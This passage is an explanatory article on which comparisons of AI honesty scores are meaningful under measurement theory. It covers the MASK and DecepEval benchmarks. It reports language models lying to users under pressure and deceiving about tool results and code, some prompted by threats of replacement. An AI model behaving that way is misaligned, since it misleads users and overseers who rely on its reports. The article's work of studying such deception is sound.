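# Which comparisons of AI honesty scores are meaningful when the scores only give an order

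## Honesty scores, rescaling and meaningful statements

An honesty score is any number reported as showing how honest an AI model is. Developers and researchers use these scores to compare models with one another and to compare a model before and after training. Some comparisons depend only on which model scores higher. Others depend on how much higher it scores, so they need scores that contain more information than a ranking. Measurement theory, which psychologists, philosophers and mathematicians developed in the mid-twentieth century, provides a way to distinguish these two kinds of comparison.

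Suppose one fine-tune, an extra round of training on an existing model, moves a model from 20 to 40 on a 100-point honesty score, and another fine-tune moves a different model from 70 to 80. The first gain is twice as many points as the second. But the first fine-tune improved honesty twice as much only if a point between 20 and 40 stands for as much honesty, on average, as a point between 70 and 80, and that needs evidence.

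Which comparisons are meaningful depends partly on where the scores came from. Many honesty scores start from a lie rate, the share of test examples on which a model states something that contradicts the belief it gave when not under pressure. MASK, a 2025 benchmark, finds lies by comparing a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. Other scores are ratings by a judge, either a person or a language model, who reads a transcript and picks a number on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10. A lie rate is based on a count, but a rating of 8 reflects only the judge's view that the transcript belongs above the 7s and below the 9s.

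### Numbers that mirror an order

If we compare stones two at a time on a balance and always give the larger number to the stone that sinks, the numbers match the results on the balance. Suppes and Zinnes (1963) generalize this idea in *Basic Measurement Theory*. They start with a set of things and the relations observed among them. Measuring the things means finding a function that gives each one a number, such that an observed relation holds between two things exactly when a chosen numerical relation holds between their numbers. They call such a function a homomorphism.

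With honesty, the things are models and the relation is "at least as honest as". Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the same construction for AI systems in general, with "at least as capable as" as the leading example. A score f mirrors the honesty order when, for any two models a and b:

a is at least as honest as b if and only if f(a) ≥ f(b).

Some patterns of observations can't be represented by a single score. If judges compare transcripts two at a time and find model A more honest than B, B more honest than C, and C more honest than A, the scores would have to satisfy f(A) > f(B) > f(C) > f(A), which is impossible. It might also be that A lies less under threats while B lies less when money is at stake, and nothing in the observations ranks one above the other overall. Perrier raises both difficulties for capability, since a system can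 excel at some tasks and lag at others. Anyone who reports a single honesty score for each model assumes that the models fall into one order.

If the scores do mirror the order, Suppes and Zinnes then ask how far the observations determine the numbers. A bare order hardly determines them at all. If φ is any strictly increasing function, so that φ(x) < φ(y) whenever x < y, then replacing every score f(a) with φ(f(a)) keeps higher scores higher and equal scores equal. The new numbers therefore mirror the order exactly as well as the old ones did. Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, pointed out that the converse also holds. If two sets of numbers mirror the same order, some strictly increasing function turns one set into the other.

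An admissible transformation changes the numbers on a scale but preserves everything the scale validly represents. If the scale represents only an order, the admissible transformations are the strictly increasing functions, also called monotone rescalings. These functions need not follow any formula. For example, Suppes and Zinnes give one that maps 1, 3, 5 and 7 to −5, 5, 289 and 993.

### Types of scale

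Richer observations leave less freedom in choosing the numbers. For example, two stones in one pan of a balance may exactly offset a third stone in the other. If the numbers must also reflect this, so that the first two add up to the third, we can choose only the unit, such as pounds or kilograms. Suppes and Zinnes classify scales by the freedom that remains. Four of the five types below go back to *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* by the psychologist Stevens (1946); the fifth is the absolute scale.

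| Scale | Admissible transformations | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one replacement of the numbers | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing function | Hardness of minerals, from scratch tests |
| Interval | x → ax + b, with a > 0 (new unit, new zero) | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | x → ax, with a > 0 (new unit only) | Weight |
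| Absolute | None except x → x | Number of people in a room |

Each set of transformations in the table lies inside the set above it. Changing pounds to kilograms is a special case of changing both unit and zero, which is a special case of a monotone rescaling. A claim that stays true under every monotone rescaling therefore also stays true under every change of unit and zero, so someone can make it without knowing whether an honesty score is ordinal or interval. A claim that needs an interval scale is riskier, because someone has to show that the score is on an interval scale.

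Suppes and Zinnes insist that nobody can determine the scale type from a list of assigned numbers alone, because it depends on the observed relations and on the numerical relations that represent them. Marchant, in *Meaningless but useful information*, illustrates this with the sentence "One can of corn weighs twice as much as a second", an example from the measurement theorist Fred Roberts. If the "weights" are ratings from 1 for light to 5 for heavy, whether the sentence is true depends on how someone numbered the ratings. If the cans are weighed on a balance, it doesn't. When a judge rates transcripts from 1 to 10, the even spacing between the ratings comes from whoever wrote the judge's instructions. That person could have labelled the same ten levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and a judge who put the same transcripts in the same levels would have conveyed the same order.

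Stevens offered a rough test for doubtful cases. If a scale still serves its purpose after all its values are squared or cubed, he wrote, it is not even an interval scale. If a laboratory uses its judge ratings only to pick the most honest of several candidate models, squaring the ratings would not change its choice, so it is using them only as an ordinal scale. Perrier also classes model leaderboards as ordinal scales, but training time and energy use as ratio scales.

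### What makes a statement meaningful

Suppes and Zinnes define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays constant under admissible transformations of the numbers in it. A statement that is "meaningless" in this technical sense can be easy to understand and true of the numbers someone has written down, but it is false of other numbers that represent the same facts equally well.

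Their example is temperature. If yesterday's maximum was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's is 110, the statement that today's maximum is 1.10 times yesterday's is true in Fahrenheit. In Celsius the maxima are 37.8 and 43.3 degrees, the ratio is 1.15, and the statement is false. A ratio of two differences, however, is the same on both scales. If the maxima on three days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 19 degrees and the second is 20, a ratio of 0.95. In Celsius the rises are 10.6 and 11.1 degrees, and the ratio is still 0.95. Subtracting one reading from another removes the effect of the different zero, and dividing the differences removes the effect of the different unit.

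The claim about the two fine-tunes has this second form, since "twice as much" is a ratio of two differences. It would be meaningful if honesty scores formed an interval scale, as thermometer readings do.

The definition took shape over about two decades. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its 19 members argued over a loudness scale that Stevens had helped to devise, and they still disagreed when they delivered their final report in 1940. Stevens answered in 1946 that the dispute was about the word "measurement". He proposed using the word for any assignment of numerals according to rules, and then asking which kind of scale the rules produced. In his scheme, each kind of scale had a set of transformations that left its form unchanged, and a statistic suited the scale if it was invariant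 under them. For example, the case at the median of a group stays at the median under any change that preserves order, but a case at the mean is sure to stay there only under changes of unit and zero.

Stevens applied invariance to statistics, and Suppes in 1959 applied it to whole statements. He contrasted "the mass of the sun is greater than 10⁶", which nobody can assess without knowing the unit, with the claim that the sun has at least ten times the earth's mass, which needs no unit. In his ordinal example, a psychologist has test scores that only rank people by intellectual ability, and wants to divide each score by the person's age. A 7-year-old scores 3 and a 12-year-old scores 7, which gives them about 0.43 and 0.58 points per year. If the scores are rescaled so that 3 becomes 6 and 7 stays at 7, their order doesn't change, but the 7-year-old now has 0.86 points per year, more than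 the 12-year-old. The same problem arises when an ordinal honesty score is divided by a model's price or size.

The general definition came later, in Suppes and Zinnes's 1963 chapter. Roberts then gave it the wording many writers now use, and credited it to those two works. Fisher (2004), in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, quotes Roberts's remark that the idea was inherent in Stevens's treatment of admissible transformations, though Stevens never stated it. According to Roberts, the definition is meant to separate assertions that make sense from those that are "just artifacts of the particular version of the scale" in use.

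Suppes and Zinnes argue that no arithmetic operation is allowed or forbidden in itself, contrary to the common claim that numbers from a weak scale may never be added or averaged. Whether an operation is acceptable depends on the statement that contains it. On an interval scale, it is meaningless to say that the maximum temperatures of two days add up to more than that of a third, but meaningful to say that January's mean maximum was higher than February's, although computing a mean involves addition. *A Theory of Appropriate Statistics*, by Adams, Fagot and Robinson, built the same idea into Stevens's programme by treating a statistic as appropriate relative to the statements people make about it, provided the truth of those statements is invariant. The test therefore applies to the statement in which an honesty score appears.

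The definition has some unresolved problems. Suppes noticed that "this object's mass is 4" and its negation are both meaningless when no unit is given, yet "its mass is 4 or it is not" is true on every scale and therefore counts as meaningful. Suppes and Zinnes conceded that invariance may be necessary but not sufficient for meaningfulness. Roberts warns in lecture slides that the definition needs amending in special cases where no admissible transformation leads from one acceptable version of a scale to another. This last problem doesn't arise for monotone rescaling of a plain ranking, since an increasing function always connects two versions of the same order.

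### Three models, rescaled twice

Models A, B and C have honesty scores of 40, 60 and 80, and the scores only rank the models. The table shows these scores and two monotone rescalings. The first squares each score and divides by 100. The second assigns new numbers in the same order without using a formula.

| | A | B | C | Step from A to B | Step from B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 40 | 60 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
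| Squared, divided by 100 | 16 | 36 | 64 | 20 | 28 |
| New numbers, same order | 10 | 70 | 75 | 60 | 5 |

"C is more honest than B" is meaningful because it is true in every row and would be true in any row we could add. A strictly increasing function, by definition, keeps the higher score higher.

The statement "C is as far above B as B is above A" is true only in the first row. In the second row, C is further above B than B is above A, and in the third it is much less far. The order of the models gives no reason to prefer the first row. If the scores formed an interval scale, both of these rescalings would be inadmissible, and only changes such as "double it and add 5" would be allowed. Such changes keep equal steps equal. This one gives 85, 125 and 165, with two steps of 40, so the statement would be meaningful.

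Squaring the scores and dividing by 100 keeps the models in the same order but reverses which fine-tune produced the larger gain. On the original scores, the first model gained 20 points, from 20 to 40, and the second gained 10, from 70 to 80. After rescaling, the first model goes from 4 to 16, a gain of 12, and the second goes from 49 to 64, a gain of 15.

Showing that a statement is meaningless is much easier than showing that it is meaningful. A single admissible rescaling that changes the statement's truth value shows that it is meaningless, and Suppes and Zinnes call constructing such a counterexample the simplest course when the answer is not obvious. A rescaling that does not change the truth value is not enough to show that the statement is meaningful. For example, "B's score is above the average of A's and C's" is false on the original scores, where the average is 60, and still false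 after squaring, where the average is 40 and B has 36. But it is true in the third row, where the average is 42.5 and B has 70. A textbook passage reproduced by Open Measure therefore asks for a proof that covers every admissible transformation.

### Meaningful, true and established

A meaningful statement can be false, because "meaningful" here requires only that acceptable rescalings never change whether the statement is true. "A is more honest than C" is false on the scores above and on every monotone rescaling of them, so it is meaningful. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes a 1985 example from Roberts, who says it is meaningful to assert that he weighs more than the elephant in the zoo because the assertion is false on every acceptable scale of weight.

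A meaningful claim can still be due to chance. Suppose two models are each tested on 100 examples, drawn separately, and the first tells the truth on 60 and the second on 63. Any monotone rescaling preserves the order of these scores, so "the second model is more honest" is a meaningful claim. But the standard error of the difference, which is its typical chance variation from one draw of examples to another, is about 7 points, more than twice the observed gap of 3. A second draw could easily put the first model ahead, so there is almost no evidence for the claim.

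More data reduces sampling error but does not make the comparison meaningful. Suppose each of the four scores in the fine-tuning example came from 10,000 separately drawn test examples. The standard error of each gain would be about 0.6 points, and there would be little doubt that the first gain was close to twice the second in points. Squaring the scores would still reverse the comparison. A larger sample gives a better estimate of what the scores would be on other examples from the same source, but it doesn't help determine whether a 20-point gain low on the scale represents more honesty than a 10-point gain higher up.

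An ordering of two models can be meaningful and well supported but still unimportant. With enough examples, a researcher could establish that one model scores 60.2 and another 60.1, but this would not interest anyone choosing between them. Because an ordinal scale doesn't give the size of the difference, showing that the difference matters requires other evidence, such as how many more lies users would encounter in a month.

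Conversely, a claim that fails the test can still be worth making. Researchers have long disputed whether they should avoid every such claim, and *Measured Inference* lists authors on both sides. Marchant gives the example that today's temperature in Paris is 1.5 times that in Brussels, in degrees Celsius. The ratio would change in Fahrenheit, but the sentence names its scale, so readers will agree on whether it is true. Suppes and Zinnes say much the same of their Fahrenheit example, and add that such a sentence describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units. "The first fine-tune raised this benchmark's score by twice as many points as the second" is the same kind of sentence. Anyone with the four scores can check it, but it leaves open whether the first fine-tune increased honesty by twice as much.

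## Deciding what the score stands for

A model that lies on 30 of 100 test prompts has a lie rate of 30%. A researcher may report this number as a description of what the model did on those prompts or as evidence of how honest the model is in general. These two uses support different comparisons.

### Counting lies and ranking honesty

On the frequency reading, a lie rate is a count divided by a total. Suppes and Zinnes classify counts as absolute scales, which leave no unit or zero to choose. If a model lies on 30 of 100 prompts, squaring its 30% lie rate gives 9%, which misstates how often it lied. If another model lies on 15 of the same prompts, the claim that the first model lied twice as often is both meaningful and true, but only for those prompts and that way of deciding what counts as a lie.

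On the trait reading, the lie rate indicates honesty as a general disposition, which nobody observes directly. Suppose three models lie on 30%, 15% and 10% of a set of mild prompts, and on 80%, 75% and 40% of a harsher set. Both sets put the models in the same order, but the gap between the first two models is three times the gap between the last two on the mild prompts and one seventh of it on the harsher ones. The counts don't show which spacing matches the trait, so the lie rate gives at most an order.

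Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate an unobserved ability from answers to test questions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports a similar view of these models, that any increasing transformation of the estimated abilities gives an equally valid model. Some researchers still defend ratio claims, for example that one student's odds of answering a class of questions correctly are twice another's. But those odds describe answers to specified questions, so the claim fits the frequency reading better than the trait reading.

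Some people may need only a claim about how often a model lies. If a company draws its test prompts at random from its own users' requests, the lie rate estimates how often those users will encounter a lie. The company can then say, without referring to an honesty trait, that one model lies half as often as another.

### How MASK scores a model

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to separate lying from being wrong. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true. They chose scenarios in which a false answer could plausibly deceive someone, such as press statements and grant proposals, rather than checking each answer for intent.

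The benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each example centers on a question with a definite answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The tester first gives the model a pressure prompt, which a person wrote to make a false answer attractive. In one kind of scenario, the model has to continue a draft that contains a falsehood. In another, its private instructions contain a fact and encourage it to tell the user something else.

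The tester then asks neutral questions to find out what the model believes. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, gives the example of asking whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo. The tester asks the direct question three times, and if the answers vary, the model counts as having no belief. If they agree, the tester asks two related questions, and a conflicting answer to either also counts as no belief. Ren and colleagues ask the related questions only for yes-or-no propositions, and they skip the neutral questions when the scenario already supplies the fact.

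A language-model judge identifies the answer, if any, that each response commits to. Scale Labs uses GPT-4o for yes-or-no propositions and o3-mini for numerical ones. The judge's instructions are strict, so "some people say" doesn't count as committing to an answer. A program then compares the model's answer under pressure with its belief, and counts the example as a lie if they differ and as honest if they match. A third category covers examples on which the model evades the question, refuses to answer or has no belief. The honesty score is 1 − P(Lie), where P(Lie) is the share of all examples that count as lies.

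A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was 4%, and repeats this under pressure, counts as honest, because its statement matches its belief.

Contributors wrote the prompts to provoke lies, so the lie rate does not estimate how often a model lies in ordinary use. According to Scale Labs, they wrote the prompts adversarially against seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini. This could make those seven look worse relative to other models.

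Ren and colleagues validated the procedure in two ways. They hand-labelled every step that relies on the judge in 150 examples, and the final verdicts on lying matched the automated ones in 86.4% of cases. They also followed up GPT-4o's answers with a question that removed the pressure and gave it a chance to admit that it had lied. With evasions excluded, these self-reports matched the automated labels in 83.6% of cases. The self-reports are the weaker check because GPT-4o sometimes stays in the role that the scenario gave it, and Scale Labs also uses GPT-4o as a judge.

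Errors of this size matter more for ratios than for order. Suppose the procedure misses 13.6% of lies and wrongly labels 13.6% of other answers as lies on every model. A model that lies on 60% of examples would get a measured rate of 0.864 × 60 + 0.136 × 40, or 57.3%. A model that lies on 20% would get 28.2%. The order is right, but the measured ratio is 2.0 when the true ratio is 3.0. If the procedure makes more mistakes on one model than on another, even the order can be wrong.

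It is harder to tell whether these lies are attempts to deceive at all. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a MASK scenario where the model plays a secret service agent and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that the facility was secure, but it also narrated the agent's posture and pulse, as in a short story. MASK would label the answer dishonest. When the researchers asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, the larger and newer ones called most of them implausible, although the question itself may have prompted the doubt. Smith and colleagues also argue that a prompt can change what a model believes. After they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim.

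Despite this criticism, the score can still be read as a frequency if the researcher says it counts contradictions, not deliberate deceptions. The criticism is a bigger problem for reading the score as a measure of a trait, because if one model treats a scenario as fiction and another takes it seriously, the difference between their lie rates partly reflects how willing each is to role-play.

### Ratios of lying and ratios of honesty

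Even on the frequency reading, a ratio depends on what the researcher counts. The table gives results that Ren and colleagues published in 2025 for ten prominent models and for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small one. Developers have since replaced these models, the newest of which date from February 2025, so the figures do not describe current systems. All values are percentages of examples, and the third and last columns are calculated from the others by subtraction.

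| Model | Honest | Evasive or no belief | Lie | Honesty score, 1 − P(Lie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 22.8 | 63.0 | 37.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8 | 25.7 | 53.5 | 46.5 |
| o3-mini | 19.6 | 31.8 | 48.6 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.7 | 30.9 | 48.4 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 33.7 | 44.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 27.2 | 29.3 | 43.5 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.7 | 32.4 | 42.9 | 57.1 |
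| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.7 | 38.9 | 33.4 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 50.4 | 28.0 | 72.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 25.8 | 26.6 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 73.0 | 13.1 | 86.9 |

Grok 2 lied on 63.0% of examples, 2.4 times as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lied on 26.6%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's honesty score, the percentage of examples on which it didn't lie, was 73.4, which is 2.0 times Grok 2's 37.0. If we count only explicitly honest answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 3.4 times as many. Ren and colleagues also gave most models each pressure prompt ten times and counted an example as a lie if the model lied in any of the ten runs. On that count the lie rates were 71.2% and 42.1%, a ratio of 1.7. All four ratios are correct, but none measures how many times as honest Claude 3.7 Sonnet is as Grok 2.

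If two models lie at different rates p and q, the first lies p/q times as often as the second, and the second's honesty score is (1 − q)/(1 − p) times the first's. These two ratios are equal only if p + q = 1. The rates for Grok 2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet add up to 0.896, so their ratios are fairly close. For models that seldom lie, the ratios are far apart. If one model lies on 4% of examples and another on 2%, the first lies twice as often, but their honesty scores are 96 and 98, a ratio of 1.02. A developer could truthfully advertise the same improvement as half as many lies or as a 2% higher honesty score.

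Differences do not have this problem. The gap between Grok 2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 36.4 points whether we count lies or their absence. Odds ratios avoid it too. Grok 2's odds of lying were 63.0 to 37.0, or 1.70, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were 26.6 to 73.4, or 0.36, so Grok 2's odds were 4.7 times as high. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's odds of not lying were higher than Grok 2's by the same factor. Both methods still compare only how often the models lied, which leaves unknown how far apart they are on the underlying trait.

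### What an evasion is worth

MASK's honesty score gives an evasion the same credit as an honest answer, because neither is a lie. Other researchers use "honesty score" to mean the share of honest answers, which gives an evasion no more credit than a lie. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a single model, and *Lies We Can See* (2026), a study of deception in a multiplayer game, both describe the MASK score as the share of honest answers.

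A paper's description of its score does not always settle which score it reports. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes its MASK score as the fraction of honest answers and gives Llama 3.3 70B 53.6% before any intervention. In Ren and colleagues' results, that model was explicitly honest on 24.7% of examples and avoided lying on 55.1%. The 53.6% is closer to the second figure, which suggests that the reported score counts evasions as honest.

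To see how much the choice matters, give every honest answer the value 1, every lie the value 0, and every evasion a value v between 0 and 1. Examples on which the model has no belief count as evasions here. At v = 0 an evasion is as bad as a lie, and at v = 1 it is as good as honesty. A model's score is then

P(honest) + v · P(evasive).

Here are two invented models, with all shares and scores in percent.

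| | Honest | Evasive | Lie | Score at v = 0 | Score at v = 0.5 | Score at v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 35 | 25 | 40 | 57.5 | 75 |
| Model B | 46 | 24 | 30 | 46 | 58 | 70 |

The scores are equal when 40 + 35v = 46 + 24v, which gives v = 6/11, or about 0.55. B scores higher below that value, and A scores higher above it. Two people who agree on every label could therefore disagree about which model is more honest.

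The same thing happens in the 2025 results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was honest more often than Llama 3.1 405B but also lied more often, so their order flips at v ≈ 0.53. Llama 3.2 1B is the extreme case because it had both the lowest lie rate and the lowest share of honest answers of the 32 models in the full results. It comes last at v = 0 and first at v = 1, and it overtakes Claude 3.7 Sonnet at v ≈ 0.71.

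Some comparisons don't depend on v. Model X scores at least as high as model Y for every v exactly when X is honest at least as often as Y and lies at most as often. To prove this, note that the three shares add up to 1, so the score can be rewritten as

(1 − v) · P(honest) + v · (1 − P(lie)).

X's score minus Y's is therefore (1 − v) times X's lead in honest answers, plus v times the amount by which Y's lie rate exceeds X's. If neither amount is negative, X scores at least as high as Y for every v from 0 to 1. Conversely, if X scores at least as high for every v, neither amount can be negative, because the difference in scores equals the first amount at v = 0 and the second at v = 1.

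By this test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 24 of the other 31 models whatever value v we give to evasions. The remaining seven, most of them small, lied less often but also gave fewer honest answers, so whether they rank above or below it depends on v.

Any single v is hard to defend because the category is mixed. It includes polite refusals, misleading omissions (which MASK does not count as lies), and questions on which the model has no stable belief. Someone might reasonably value a refusal at 0.8 and a misleading omission at 0.1.

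One commenter on the benchmark proposed leaving out evasive answers and reporting P(honest | honest or lie), the share of the remaining answers that are honest. Model A scores 40/65, or 61.5%, narrowly ahead of model B at 46/76, or 60.5%. But this metric also implicitly assigns a value to evasions. If r is a model's score, then r = P(honest) + r · P(evasive), so each model's evasions are valued at that model's own score, 0.615 for A and 0.605 for B. A model that answers two questions honestly and evades the other 98 scores 100%.

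The benchmark's creators replied that they had been unsure whether it was fair to compare models after dropping different examples for each one. The proposed metric would use 27% of the examples for Llama 3.2 1B and 77% for Grok 2. They had calculated a version that drops only the examples on which a model has no belief. They considered it as valid as their main metric and found similar overall results with both. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* bases its discussion on a normalized score of this kind. The creators preferred to keep evasions in the total because a model that evades every question has told no outright lies, but they acknowledged that lies of omission still manipulate what users believe.

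A score with only two outcomes escapes the whole problem. Suppose a tester gives each lie the value a and every other answer a larger value b. A model with lie rate p then has the average

a + (b − a)(1 − p),

which is the honesty score 1 − p with a new unit and a new zero. However the tester relabels two values, a straight line connects the old pair with the new one. For example, if a lie is worth −5 and any other answer 20, models that avoid lying on 60%, 80% and 90% of examples average 10, 15 and 17.5. The first step is still twice the second. With three outcomes, a change of unit and zero can fix the values of a lie and an honest answer, but the value of an evasion remains free.

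So if a researcher asks only whether the model lied, nobody has to choose v. This argument applies only to the values given to individual answers. It does not show that equal steps in the lie rate are equal steps in the trait, so the lie rate, read as a measure of the trait, still gives at most an order.

### What an order of honesty requires

Lie rates always put models in some order, but it may not be an order of honesty. *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement* summarizes the physicist's view that measurement must begin by showing that the relation used to order things is asymmetrical and transitive, so that comparisons never form a circle. Perrier adds that the relation should be consistent across repeated tests.

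Checking transitivity requires comparing models in pairs, because an average can hide a cycle. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often nine recent models deceived on three families of tasks: reporting software tool results, writing code, and carrying out long projects with many steps. Each task had a neutral version and an induced version, which added a possible incentive to deceive, such as a threat of replacement or a reward. Here are the deception rates (in percent) of four models on the induced versions.

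| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 54.80 | 40.05 | 99.64 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 78.40 | 43.50 | 98.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 80.63 | 21.86 | 99.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.21 | 68.10 | 78.59 |

Suppose "more honest" means deceiving less often in at least two of the three families. Then Grok 4.5 is more honest than V4-Flash (in tool use and coding), V4-Flash is more honest than V4-Pro (in tool use and long projects), and V4-Pro is more honest than Grok 4.5 (in coding and long projects). This cycle could be due to chance, because some of the margins are tiny, such as the 0.19 points between V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 on long projects. Averaging each model's three rates gives 64.8, 73.5 and 67.3, which ranks the models but doesn't show the cycle.

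The scores must also reflect one dimension. V4-Pro deceived more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 5 in tool use, but less than a third as often in coding. Both gaps exceed 44 points, too large to attribute to chance. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reversal may come from differences in training, such as how developers weighed honesty against completing tasks. Whatever the cause, no single order of these two models is right for both kinds of work, though a researcher could still rank them separately for each.

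Different sets of prompts should also give the same order, but in *DecepEval* they rarely do. On long projects, Grok 4.5 had the second-lowest deception rate of the nine models in the neutral versions and the highest in the induced versions. The three task families, each in two versions, give six rankings, and only five of the 36 pairs of models kept the same order in all six. GPT 5.6-Sol, for example, always had a lower rate than Grok 4.5. Chance may explain some of the disagreements, since several pairs changed order because of a difference of less than one point, but it can't explain the largest ones.

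Even when the prompts stay the same, the order of two models can depend on whether the score counts lies in a single run or examples where the model lies at least once in several runs. In a single run of MASK, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small model, lied on 26.9% of examples and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 33.4%. But over ten runs, Qwen lied at least once on 57.7% of examples and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 44.7%.

Agreement between two tests' rankings is informative only if the tests measure the same trait. *Lies We Can See* compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won as the imposter in a game of deception, and found no significant relationship. This is weak evidence against the MASK order, because winning takes skill at deceiving, whereas MASK tests whether a model lies under pressure. The sample is also small. With 12 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5%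 level.

Finally, the scores must not simply rank models by how much they know. Ren and colleagues criticize developers who present tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty, because a model can do better on them just by knowing more. MASK instead compares a model's statements with its beliefs, but knowledge still affects the score because examples on which a model has no belief don't count as lies. Suppose two models each lie on half of the examples about which they have a belief. If one has beliefs about 90% of the examples and the other about 40%, their lie rates are 45% and 20%, and their honesty scores are 55 and 80. The less knowledgeable model looks much more honest, although both are equally likely to contradict a belief they hold.

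This probably contributes to Llama 3.2 1B's high score, since its beliefs were accurate on only 23.0% of examples. Scale Labs acknowledges that the honesty score rises when a model's beliefs are unclear. Dropping the examples where a model has no belief would give both invented models a score of 50. But the two scores would then come from different examples. The order could still be wrong if the more knowledgeable model's extra examples were also more tempting.

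## Checking claims about single scores, gains and training curves

Suppose a test correctly ranks models by honesty, but its scores contain no information beyond the ranking. We can then check a claim based on the scores in three steps.

1. Write the claim as a formula in the scores.
2. Replace every score x in the formula with f(x), where f can be any strictly increasing function.
3. Either prove that the new formula is true whenever the old one is and false whenever the old one is, or find one f that changes its truth value.

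Every score in the claim has to go through the same f because all the scores are on one scale. If A's score came from MASK and B's came from a judge who rates transcripts from 1 to 10, each scale would have its own f. Even "A is more honest than B" would then fail, because neither scale's order determines whether 70% on MASK is above or below a rating of 8.

Finding a suitable f is fairly easy, because a claim usually involves only a few scores and only the values of f at those scores matter. We can replace the scores with any new numbers in the same order, because straight lines through the resulting points give a strictly increasing function.

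We can check a claim without testing every rescaling by asking whether the ranking, including ties, is enough to determine if the claim is true. If it is, no rescaling can change the answer, because rescaling preserves the ranking. If it isn't, two sets of scores with the same ranking give different answers. A strictly increasing function turns one set into the other, so rescaling can change the answer.

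### Claims about levels and changes

In the table, a, b, c and r are the scores of models A, B, C and R, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after training.

| Claim | Formula | Under monotone rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| A is more honest than B | a > b | Survives |
| A is twice as honest as B | a = 2b | Fails |
| A leads B by more than B leads C | a − b > b − c | Fails |
| A improved and B got worse | a₁ > a₀ and b₁ < b₀ | Survives |
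| A passed the level of reference model R | a₀ < r < a₁ | Survives |

"A is more honest than B" is meaningful because any rescaling f that preserves order gives f(a) > f(b) exactly when a > b. "A is twice as honest as B" is not, because such a rescaling can change the ratio. If A scores 80 and B scores 40, squaring the scores and dividing by 100 gives 64 and 16, so A now has four times B's score. The ratio would be meaningless even on an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius.

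The order of the scores alone doesn't show that A leads B by more than B leads C. If the scores are 90, 60 and 40, the leads are 30 and 20. Scores of 63, 60 and 40 are in the same order, but the leads are 3 and 20. Testing the claim with only a couple of formulas can miss this. Squaring the original scores and dividing by 100 gives leads of 45 and 20, and taking square roots gives 1.7 and 1.4, so A's lead over B is still the larger one in both cases.

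"A improved and B got worse" is still meaningful when scores only give an order, because it consists of two claims about order. Geneticists rely on the same fact when they study whether a gene's effect depends on the environment. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* gives the example of a genetic factor that increases a trait in one environment and decreases it in another. Its effects in the two environments have opposite directions on every scale that keeps the order of the trait's values.

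A claim that A improved while B got worse needs separate evidence for each change. Suppose A rises by 6 points and B falls by 1, and each change has a standard error of 2 points. The two changes differ by 7 points, with a standard error of about 2.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. But B's fall alone could easily be due to chance, and if B really improved slightly, the claim is false.

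The claim about reference model R still holds after rescaling because R's score is rescaled along with A's. A fixed threshold stays where it is, so a claim that A has passed it may not hold. If A moves from 60 to 80, it passes 70, but if scores are squared and divided by 100, A moves from 36 to 64 and stays below 70. "A now avoids lying on more than 70% of these prompts" is still a valid statement about frequency. For a claim about the trait, a developer can use a model as the threshold, such as its own previous release tested on the same prompts.

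### When one gain is larger than another

The claim "gain 1 is larger than gain 2" can pass even though it compares two differences. Whether it does depends on where the four scores lie.

Let gain 1 go from a to b and gain 2 from c to d, with both models improving. Gain 2 is nested inside gain 1 if a ≤ c and d ≤ b, and the two gains don't cover exactly the same stretch. For any strictly increasing f, we can split the rescaled gain 1 into three parts:

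f(b) − f(a) = [f(c) − f(a)] + [f(d) − f(c)] + [f(b) − f(d)].

The middle part is the rescaled gain 2. The other two parts can't be negative, because a ≤ c and d ≤ b. At least one of them is positive, because the stretches differ. Gain 1 is therefore larger under every monotone rescaling. For example, a gain from 40 to 80 is larger than a gain from 50 to 70, however much honesty a point represents at each level.

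Now suppose that each gain covers part of the scale that the other does not. Then one gain must start lower and end lower than the other. Call it gain 1, so that a < c and b < d. Only gain 1 covers the stretch from a to the lower of b and c, and only gain 2 covers the stretch from the higher of b and c to d.

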